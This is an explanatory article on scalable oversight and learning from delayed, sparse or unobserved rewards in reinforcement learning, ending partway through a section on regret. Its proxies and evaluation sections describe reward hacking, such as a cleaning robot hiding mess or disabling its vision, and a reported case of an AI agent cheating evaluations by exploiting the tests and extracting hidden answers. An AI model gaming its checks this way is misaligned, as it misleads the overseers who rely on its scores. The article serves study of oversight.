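# Scalable oversight and learning from delayed feedback in reinforcement learning

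## Late, sparse and missing feedback, and why oversight meets all three

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical grade for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher grades. Researchers have applied the method to games, robotics and medicine, and more recently to language models that write code and do mathematics, where a computer can check the answer automatically. In other tasks, the grade may come late or not at all. A move early in a game can settle the result fifty moves later, it can take a year to find out whether a research idea works, and a person does not have time to grade a hundred thousand pieces of work carefully.

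Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an agent well when careful evaluation is too slow, expensive or difficult to apply to everything the agent does. The overseer may be a person, a group or another AI model. The agent learns from rewards based on the overseer's judgements, so a shortage of the overseer's time becomes a reinforcement learning problem.

### The basic vocabulary

At each time step $t$, a robot that cleans offices observes a state $s_t$ (what its camera shows, how full the bucket is), takes an action $a_t$ (a turn of the wheels, a stroke of the mop) and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. One complete attempt at the task, such as an evening's cleaning, is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory.

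The agent's goal, in the standard formulation that Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) use in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, is to maximize the sum of its discounted rewards. Counted from step $t$ to the last step $T$ of the episode, that sum is the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 and usually less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it keeps less than 0.003% and has practically no effect on what the agent learns. The optimization horizon is the number of steps of future reward that training takes into account when it adjusts an action. It can be shortened gradually by lowering $\gamma$, or abruptly by cutting off the sum of rewards after a fixed number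 of steps.

An agent has to act before anyone knows the return, so most methods estimate it. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to be expected from state $s$ if the agent goes on following policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$. The difference between them is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

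which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. A typical training rule makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Estimating the advantage well requires credit assignment, the work of finding out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward.

### Four separate difficulties

The office-cleaning robot is the running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. One objective the paper suggests for the robot is how happy the user would be with the office after inspecting it in detail for a few hours, which is easy to state but very hard to compute. At least four things can go wrong with feedback of this kind, not only delay, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

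A delayed reward is one that an action causes many steps later in the same episode, so $a_t$ affects $r_{t+k}$ for some large $k$. Suppose the robot forgets to rinse its mop at the start of the evening and the floor dries streaky an hour later. The robot receives its penalty as soon as the streaks appear, but by then it has made thousands of wheel turns and mop strokes since the mistake, and any of them might be to blame. Working out which action caused the penalty is a credit assignment problem.

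A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. If the robot gets 1 when the whole office is spotless and 0 at all other times, an untrained robot may receive only zeros for weeks. It observes every zero, and each is accurate, but they don't distinguish a half-clean kitchen from an untouched one. The robot has to succeed by chance before it has anything to learn from, so this is mostly an exploration problem. Rewards can also be delayed without being sparse. A robot that earns a point for every crumb gets frequent feedback all evening, but it still has to work out where the streaks came from.

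A late score reaches the learner after it has taken further actions or gone through further training. If the user finishes inspecting Monday's office on Wednesday, the robot has by then cleaned two more offices, perhaps repeating Monday's mistake in both. Its developers may also have updated its policy, in which case the score applies to the old one. Even if the robot made only one decision on Monday, so that there is no credit to divide among decisions, the score still arrives two days late.

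An unobserved reward counts towards the agent's true performance although the agent never receives it. The user has no time to inspect most offices, so the agent gets no reward signal for them, but the user's satisfaction with those offices matters just as much. Parisi and colleagues write the missing observation as $\bot$ to distinguish it from a reward of zero. A learner that fills each gap with a zero will treat uninspected work as worthless.

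Parisi and colleagues use a small example to show why unobserved reward is more than an extreme case of sparse reward. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. It sees a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is high enough, the best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning that they assign high values to untried actions and reduce them when the actual rewards turn out lower. This works when rewards are visible, because the agent tries the small coin, lowers its estimate and moves on. But if the agent doesn't push the button, it never observes a reward that would correct its estimates, so both coins keep the same inflated value and it returns to the nearer one indefinitely.

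Adding more feedback does not fix this in the example. Every empty tile now carries a penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin, so the agent sees informative feedback at each step. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner. To learn the best policy, it must at some point take an action already known to reduce its return, purely to see a reward.

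The inspection that takes a few hours combines all four difficulties. It can reveal damage done early in the evening, it produces one number for thousands of actions, that number arrives days later, and most evenings never receive one.

### Proxies and reward hacking

If a careful inspection takes three hours and training takes 100,000 episodes, inspecting every episode would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of one person's full-time work. Amodei and colleagues called the problem of ensuring safe behaviour with only limited access to the true objective "scalable oversight". In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray cellphones aside. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but they will answer only a limited number of questions.

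Their formulation assumes that the designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way of evaluating it, and is limited only in how often they can do so. This is a fair assumption for judging whether an office is clean, but an optimistic one for checking a mathematical proof that the overseer cannot follow, where more time may not help. Scalable oversight in the wider sense also includes such cases.

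In practice, designers train on a proxy, a cheaper or earlier signal that stands in for the evaluation they care about. For the cleaning robot, Amodei and colleagues suggest checking whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, or whether the floor has any visible dirt. Either proxy would work well enough for judging a robot that is trying to clean, but training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, which for visible dirt may be covering it up. Amodei and colleagues also proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes.

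Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, which can switch off its vision. In another example, a designer notices that a robot's cleaning success is ordinarily proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, and so rewards bleach use. The robot can then pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use did correlate with clean floors, but only while nothing was optimizing for it. They also cite a real case, in which a circuit designed by a genetic algorithm to keep time turned into a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC. Some hacks, called multi-step reward hacks, need several actions in combination, as when a robot makes a mess to earn reward for clearing it up.

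Late feedback makes reward hacking harder to correct. Suppose an agent trained to clean a room hides the mess under a rug. A glance from the doorway would miss it, but a few hours of inspection would probably find it. If tonight's reward is based on the glance and the inspection comes next week, training reinforces the hiding for a week, or permanently if nobody inspects. Delaying every update until the inspection is done would avoid this, but the agent could then learn only as fast as people can inspect its work.

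### Longer tasks and slower checks

How long are the tasks in question? METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them in human time. Its metric first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to each AI agent's successes and failures. With $h$ for the human completion time, the curve has the form

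$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log h)}}$$

and the 50% time horizon is the value of $h$ at which the predicted chance of success is one half, $h = e^{a/b}$. It describes the difficulty of a task and has little to do with how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

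*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, added much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week would be about twenty times o3's horizon, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the newer one is second-hand.

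The exact time horizons are uncertain, though the direction of the trend looks secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's calculation with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

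A more serious objection is that METR chose tasks with success criteria that a computer can check, which it acknowledges are cleaner than most paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, agents' estimated success rate on tasks that take a human four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He may well be right, but that does not make the overseer's job much easier, because at a success rate of 35% somebody still has to find out which attempts succeeded.

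Checking can easily take longer than the work. METR launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, and says they should in theory finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Part of that time goes to setting up the model and restarting broken runs, and part goes to human reviewers, who look for reward hacks in runs that software or colleagues have flagged. The quality of the check also affects the result. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than by algorithm.

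Agents also game the algorithmic checks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, which if anything makes the findings more credible. If a training process had rewarded passing those tests and failed to catch the exploits, it would have rewarded the exploits.

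Some work has no automatic check to game. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes one such task from the November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, though newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this, or to choosing a research direction, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

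## 1961 to 1999: carrying a late reward back to earlier actions

A game of chess ends in one result after many decisions. In his survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) asked how a learning program should divide the credit for a win among the decisions that led to it. He called this the credit assignment problem. He wrote that if a task involves one million decisions, a program could give each a millionth of the credit, but that this works only if the decisions are sufficiently independent, and that machines with such independent decisions were weak problem solvers.

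Minsky's example of failure was a program by Friedberg that was meant to learn to write programs. It generated 64 random instructions for a simulated computer and ran them on a simple task, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. After a success, it made each of those instructions more likely to appear again in the same position. The program solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky thought it failed because it credited instructions individually, although they work only in combination. He argued that credit belongs to groups of instructions, such as subroutines.

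Minsky thought that hard problems would need some local definition of success, well before the final result. He suggested, among other things, a device that learns which signals usually come just before a reward and issues its own reward when it detects them. He also saw the danger that the system's values might drift away from anything useful. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already did something similar to what Minsky suggested. Playing out a whole game for each learning step took too much computation, so at each move the program compared its direct evaluation of the position with one obtained by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the difference.

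### Monte Carlo returns

The simplest version of the problem leaves the policy fixed and asks only for the value of each state. A Monte Carlo method plays an episode to the end, computes the return $G_t$ that actually followed each state, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[G_t - V(s_t)]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

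Suppose ten states lie in a row. The agent starts in state 1, moves one state to the right at each step, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving state 10, which ends the episode. All other rewards are zero. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the correct values are 1 for state 10, 0.9 for state 9, and $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, for state 1. All estimates start at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After the first episode, Monte Carlo moves the estimate for state 1 halfway to the observed return, to about 0.19. After the second episode, the estimate is about 0.29, and each further episode halves the remaining error.

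The method requires only that episodes end, that the policy stay the same, and that the agent keep visiting the state. If the learner then takes the plain average of the returns, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ to $1/n$ on the $n$th visit, the estimate converges to the correct value by the law of large numbers. This holds even if the state description leaves out something important about the past. However, the learner must remember the whole episode and learns nothing until it ends.

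### Temporal-difference learning

A forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and at 75% on Tuesday. Even before Saturday, the forecaster has some reason to think that Monday's forecast was too low. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) used this example to introduce methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions. Sutton counted Samuel's checkers program as the earliest well-known case, but nobody had yet explained why such methods worked.

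Sutton's main equations concern the prediction of a single final outcome. In the version with rewards and discounting that reinforcement learning uses, the one-step rule is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error. It compares the old estimate for $s_t$ with a slightly better-informed one, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The learner can apply the rule at every step and only has to remember the previous state.

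This is slow in the row of ten states. During the first episode, every $\delta_t$ is zero until the agent leaves state 10, when the reward of 1 raises that state's value to 0.5. In the second episode, the agent moves from state 9 to state 10, whose value is no longer zero, so the value of state 9 rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. The reward's effect moves back one state per episode and reaches state 1 in episode 10, where it raises the value to only about 0.0004. The estimate for state 1 takes until episode 19 to reach 0.19, the value Monte Carlo gave it after a single episode.

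Sutton noticed the same delay and suggested storing the sequence and updating it backwards. The value of state 1 would then change in the first episode, but only by 0.0004 at a learning rate of 0.5, because each state's value changes by half as much as the next state's. Working backwards also means waiting for the end of the episode, which loses the method's main practical convenience.

### Eligibility traces

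Sutton's more general method, TD(λ), lets each temporal-difference error correct several earlier states at once. Every state has an eligibility trace $e(s)$, a number that records how recently the agent was there. At each step, all traces shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ and the trace of the current state goes up by 1. Then every state's value changes in proportion to its trace:

$$e(s) \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e(s)$$

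The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, only the current state has a trace, which gives the one-step rule again. At 1, traces fade only through discounting, and the total correction over an episode matches Monte Carlo. (Sutton proved an exact equivalence of this kind for linear predictions that the learner updates after each complete sequence.) In the row of ten states, the trace of state 1 has shrunk to $(0.9\lambda)^9$ by the time the reward arrives. These are the estimates after one episode:

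| State | Correct value | Monte Carlo | One-step TD | TD with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.08 |

A trace assigns credit by recency alone. If a mistake at the start of a long episode causes a penalty at the end, the harmless actions just before the penalty receive most of the blame, and the learner has to correct this over many episodes.

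### Bias and variance

The row of ten states is the best possible case for Monte Carlo over one-step learning, because nothing in it is random. In Sutton's example, a player knows that a game position is bad because it has led to a loss 90% of the time. In a new game, the player reaches an unfamiliar position, passes from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. Monte Carlo credits the unfamiliar position with a win. Temporal-difference learning rates it about as poor as the bad position, which is the better conclusion because the win was luck.

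He tested this on a random walk with seven states, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches one of the ends, and the task is to predict the chance of finishing on the right. Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, $\lambda = 0$ gave the smallest error and $\lambda = 1$ the largest. $\lambda = 1$ did worst even though it fits the training outcomes as closely as possible, because ten walks contain a good deal of luck and it fits the luck too. One-step learning, $\lambda = 0$, converges to the predictions that follow from the most likely transition probabilities, given the data. With only one pass through each set, the best $\lambda$ was near 0.3, because one-step learning was too slow to carry the outcomes back to earlier states.

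The two kinds of error here are bias, which is how far off an estimate is on average, and variance, which is how much it scatters from one sample to the next. Both appear in the ten-state row if every step also pays a random +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin. The correct values stay the same, because the coin tosses average to zero. A Monte Carlo return from state 1 still averages 0.39, but it now contains ten coin tosses and has a variance of

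$$1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots + 0.81^9 \approx 4.6,$$

or a standard deviation of about 2.15. That is more than five times the value that the learner is trying to estimate, and getting the standard error of the average down to 0.1 takes about 460 episodes. The one-step target for state 1 contains a single coin toss, with a variance of 1, plus whatever error the estimate for state 2 happens to have. At the start that error is a bias of exactly the kind that held up learning before: the estimate for state 2 is zero, so the target averages zero when it should average 0.39.

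Intermediate values of $\lambda$ trade one error against the other, and the best setting depends on how long and how noisy the episodes are.

Sutton also proved that one-step learning converges, the first such proof for a method of this type. The theorem assumes that the next state depends only on the current one (the Markov property) and that every sequence eventually ends. It also assumes that predictions are linear functions of the state's features and that the feature vectors of different states are linearly independent, which is true of a table with one entry per state. If the learning rate is small enough, the expected values of the predictions then converge to the correct values, although individual predictions can keep fluctuating around them.

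This reasoning depends on the Markov property. Suppose the bad position usually leads to defeat, but always leads to victory when the unfamiliar position comes before it. Monte Carlo would learn this easily. One-step learning would keep undervaluing the unfamiliar position, because it judges the position only by what comes next. Any agent can fail in the same way if its view of the current state omits an earlier event that still matters, such as failing to rinse a mop.

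### What the discount factor hides

Discounting reduces the value of a late reward whether the agent uses Monte Carlo or temporal-difference learning. In the row of ten states with $\gamma = 0.9$, the final reward of 1 is worth only 0.39 at the start. If the agent could leave from state 1 for an immediate reward of 0.4, the best policy would be to leave. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the final reward is worth 0.91 at the start, so the agent should carry on.

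Lowering $\gamma$ to make learning easier therefore also changes the task. A lower discount factor reduces the variance of returns, because fewer random later events count towards them, and it credits each action mainly with the rewards that soon follow. But the agent then ignores consequences beyond the optimization horizon, including ones that the designer cares about.

All of these methods also depend on a real outcome eventually arriving. Bootstrapping lets the learner use Tuesday's estimate of Saturday's weather to revise Monday's, but this helps only if Tuesday's estimates have been corrected against the weather on enough past Saturdays. If the learner never finds out whether it rained, its predictions can become consistent with one another and still be wrong.

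### Q-learning

Chris Watkins, then at Philips Research Labs in England, took the step from predicting the value of a fixed policy to learning which actions to choose. On a page titled *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls reading a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson about learning to balance a pole. The algorithm fascinated him, but it seemed unconnected to any existing theory. He found the theory in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a set of techniques for calculating the best policy when all the probabilities and rewards are known in advance. He asked whether an animal facing such a problem could learn the best policy while seeing one state at a time and knowing none of the probabilities.

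His doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), treats reinforcement learning as dynamic programming that the agent carries out step by step from experience. The simplest of its algorithms, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state and updates it after each step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1},b) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

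The rule resembles one-step temporal-difference learning, except that it uses a maximum to value the next state by the best action available there. The agent need not take that action. It can explore, make deliberate mistakes or learn from someone else's recorded steps, and the estimates will still describe the best policy rather than the one that produced the data. Methods with this property are called off-policy.

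The thesis only sketched a proof of convergence. Peter Dayan, a graduate student at Edinburgh, wrote to Watkins that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two published a full proof in *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992). They imagine that the agent writes each step of its experience on a card. Drawing from the deck according to certain rules defines an artificial decision problem, for which the agent's current estimates are exactly correct. As the deck grows, the artificial problem comes to resemble the real one, so the estimates approach the correct values for the real one.

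The proof covers a finite number of states and actions with bounded rewards, and it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the learning rates $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \dots$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets the estimate correct a bad starting value, however far off it is, and the second makes the effect of random noise shrink to zero. A rate of $1/i$ meets both. The constant rate of 0.5 in the ten-state example breaks the second condition, which is harmless there only because the rewards are not random. The agent must also store its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations, including the neural networks that most later systems use.

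Convergence can also be very slow. In his recollections, Watkins gives the example of a 500-by-500 grid in which the agent takes a random action a tenth of the time and restarts at a random place whenever it reaches the target. Halfway through training, the learned values are still spreading outwards from the target, and the agent has no effective policy where they have not reached. It also keeps following roundabout paths that it happened to find early. Optimistic starting values would prevent this, but in a large problem they would make the agent explore far too much. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning provides only half an algorithm, and that the other half is controlling exploration.

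### REINFORCE, baselines and the advantage

Another approach skips the values and adjusts the policy directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented a family of such methods for neural networks under the name REINFORCE. Most of the paper is about immediate rewards, but one version handles an episode of many steps with a single reward $R$ at the end. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy, the update after each episode is

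$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ makes the chosen action more likely. The update makes all the actions of an episode more likely if the reward is above the baseline $b$, and less likely if it is below.

Why should such a crude rule work? The expected reward is the sum, over every possible trajectory $\tau$, of the probability $P_\theta(\tau)$ times the reward $R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, its gradient is

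$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient and leave the update rule, which the agent can compute without a model of the environment. Williams proved that for any algorithm of this family, the average update never points away from the direction of increasing expected reward, and that with a single learning rate for all parameters it points exactly along the gradient. This guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning, because following a gradient can end at a policy that no small change improves but that is far from the best. But the guarantee does not require a table or a state description that satisfies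 the Markov property.

The baseline does not affect the average update as long as it does not depend on the action chosen. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1 whatever $\theta$ is, so

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = 0,$$

and multiplying by a constant $b$ leaves zero. It can make a large difference to the variance, though. Suppose that a policy with one parameter chooses left or right with equal probability, that left pays 10 and right pays 11, and that the gradient term is −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right. Without a baseline, the update is $-5\alpha$ after a left and $+5.5\alpha$ after a right. The average is a small step in the correct direction, $0.25\alpha$, but individual updates are about twenty times larger and point both ways. With a baseline of 10.5, the update is $+0.25\alpha$ in either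 case.

Williams suggested using a running average of past rewards as the baseline, or a prediction that depends on the current input. His theorem gave no basis for choosing among baselines, and he could cite only a general belief that having one helps. In a long episode, the natural choice is the value function $V(s_t)$. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so the learner can replace the episode's total reward with the return $G_t$ from that step on, and subtract $V(s_t)$. The average return after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so $G_t - V(s_t)$ estimates the advantage, $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$.

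An accurate value function can make credit assignment much less noisy. Suppose that each of Minsky's million decisions independently adds a point to the final score or subtracts one, and that the agent begins by choosing at random. REINFORCE with a constant baseline credits every decision with the whole score. The other 999,999 decisions give that score a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the effect of any single decision begins to stand out only after roughly a million games. With an accurate value function, the predicted final score changes by exactly one point after each decision. With $\gamma = 1$, the temporal-difference error $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ equals that change, with no noise from the rest of the game.

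Researchers call this combination an actor-critic method, in which the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. The pole-balancing program that had inspired Watkins was an early example. The critic still has to learn its values from the same late rewards, and an inaccurate critic brings back the bias of bootstrapping.

### Potential-based reward shaping

The methods so far take the rewards as given. In reward shaping, a designer adds rewards to encourage progress towards a distant goal. This is the obvious remedy for sparse rewards, but it is risky. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. They found that rewarding progress could teach it to ride in circles, because it could earn a reward on every lap for the stretch that headed towards the goal.

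This can happen in the ten-state row if the agent can also step left and the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for every step to the right. From state 10, finishing gives a reward of at most 1.3, including the bonus. Stepping back to state 9, returning, and repeating this forever has a discounted value of $0.9 \times 0.3 / (1 - 0.81)$, or about 1.42, so the best policy is never to finish.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which gives each state a number, for example one that rises as the goal gets nearer. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

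$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state of higher potential earns a reward, and moving back costs one. Over a whole episode, discounted as usual, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of the end state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The same holds from any later step, so the shaped action values are $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the ranking of the actions, their advantages and the best policy stay the same. Riding in a circle no longer earns extra reward, because the cyclist loses in one half of the lap what it gained in the other.

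Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward for transitions may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. In the ten-state row, a bonus of 0.1 per step to the right would have been too small to keep the agent from finishing.

How much shaping helps depends on the potential. If $\Phi$ equals the correct value of each state, then in the row of ten states every step to the right gets a shaped reward of exactly zero, including the last, where the potential of state 10 cancels the reward of 1. Every step to the left immediately gets a negative shaped reward equal in size to 19% of the current state's value. An agent with this potential could avoid mistakes by looking only one step ahead, and the delay would no longer matter. Return redistribution, a later family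 of methods, aims for a similar effect by moving the final reward to the steps that led to it. But a designer who knew the correct values would not need to train the agent. In practice, designers use rough guesses, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals already reached.

When the guesses are rough, learning may speed up only a little. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 comparison on a humanoid robot, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally relative to ordinary shaping. But its results depended much less on the size of the added rewards, which saves a good deal of tuning.

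The guarantee also covers only the added reward. A cleaning robot that makes a mess to get a reward for clearing it up is exploiting the same kind of loop as the cyclist. If the reward for tidiness is an addition, a potential of minus one per item of litter removes the gain from the loop. At $\gamma = 0.9$, dropping an item gives a reward of −0.9, and picking it up on the next step gives 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so the two cancel. But if the robot's original reward already includes a reward for each item it picks up, making a mess may be the best policy from the start, and potential-based shaping will preserve it.

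## 2009 onward: what it costs when scores arrive late

Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning assume that the agent sees each reward as soon as it occurs, even if the action that caused it came much earlier in the episode. But a person who presses a button to approve a robot's turn responds a fraction of a second late, when the robot may already have turned again. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a learner designed for this kind of feedback.

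### A trainer with two keys

A person trains a TAMER agent by watching it on a screen and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's response to each action in each state, and it takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects, so each press can serve as a direct label of recent behaviour. If the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves its model unchanged instead of treating the missing score as a zero, since the trainer may have stopped watching.

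One of the two test tasks was Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second and the trainer has time to judge each placement. The other was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gather enough speed to reach the top. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can respond in under 200. They therefore chose a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the credit

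$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

which is the probability that the trainer meant that action. For Mountain Car, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. An eligibility trace would have given the most credit to the latest action, which the trainer cannot yet have reacted to. The agent then compares the press with its prediction for this weighted mixture of actions and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

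Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The other algorithms that Knox and Stone listed cleared five lines or fewer at that stage, though some later did far better, with one reaching 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents in runs of 20 episodes. On average, these agents beat a temporal-difference learner tuned for quick results. They beat one tuned for all 20 episodes only in the first five, after which the two were about equal. The Mountain Car experiment shows that people can train an agent despite the lag, but not how much the delay distribution helped, because Knox and Stone did not run it without the spreading of credit.

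### Regret

Longer delays also force the learner to keep making decisions before it knows how earlier ones turned out. A website may have to choose advertisements for many more visitors before it finds out whether the first one clicked. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) studies how much this harms the learner's performance. In its model, each report carries a timestamp, so the learner knows which decision the report concerns, unlike in TAMER.

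They measured the cost as regret, the difference between what the best fixed choice would have earned and what the learner actually earned. If $r_t(a)$ is the reward for option $a$ in round $t$, and the learner chooses $a_t$, then the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

Good learners typically have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round) and 1,000 after a million rounds (0.001 per round).

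Joulani and colleagues found that the effect of delay depends on the environment. In a stochastic problem, every round is an independent draw from the same distribution, as when each advertisement has a fixed chance of a click. Delay then adds a fixed amount to the regret:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \mathbb{E}[R_T^{\text{base}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

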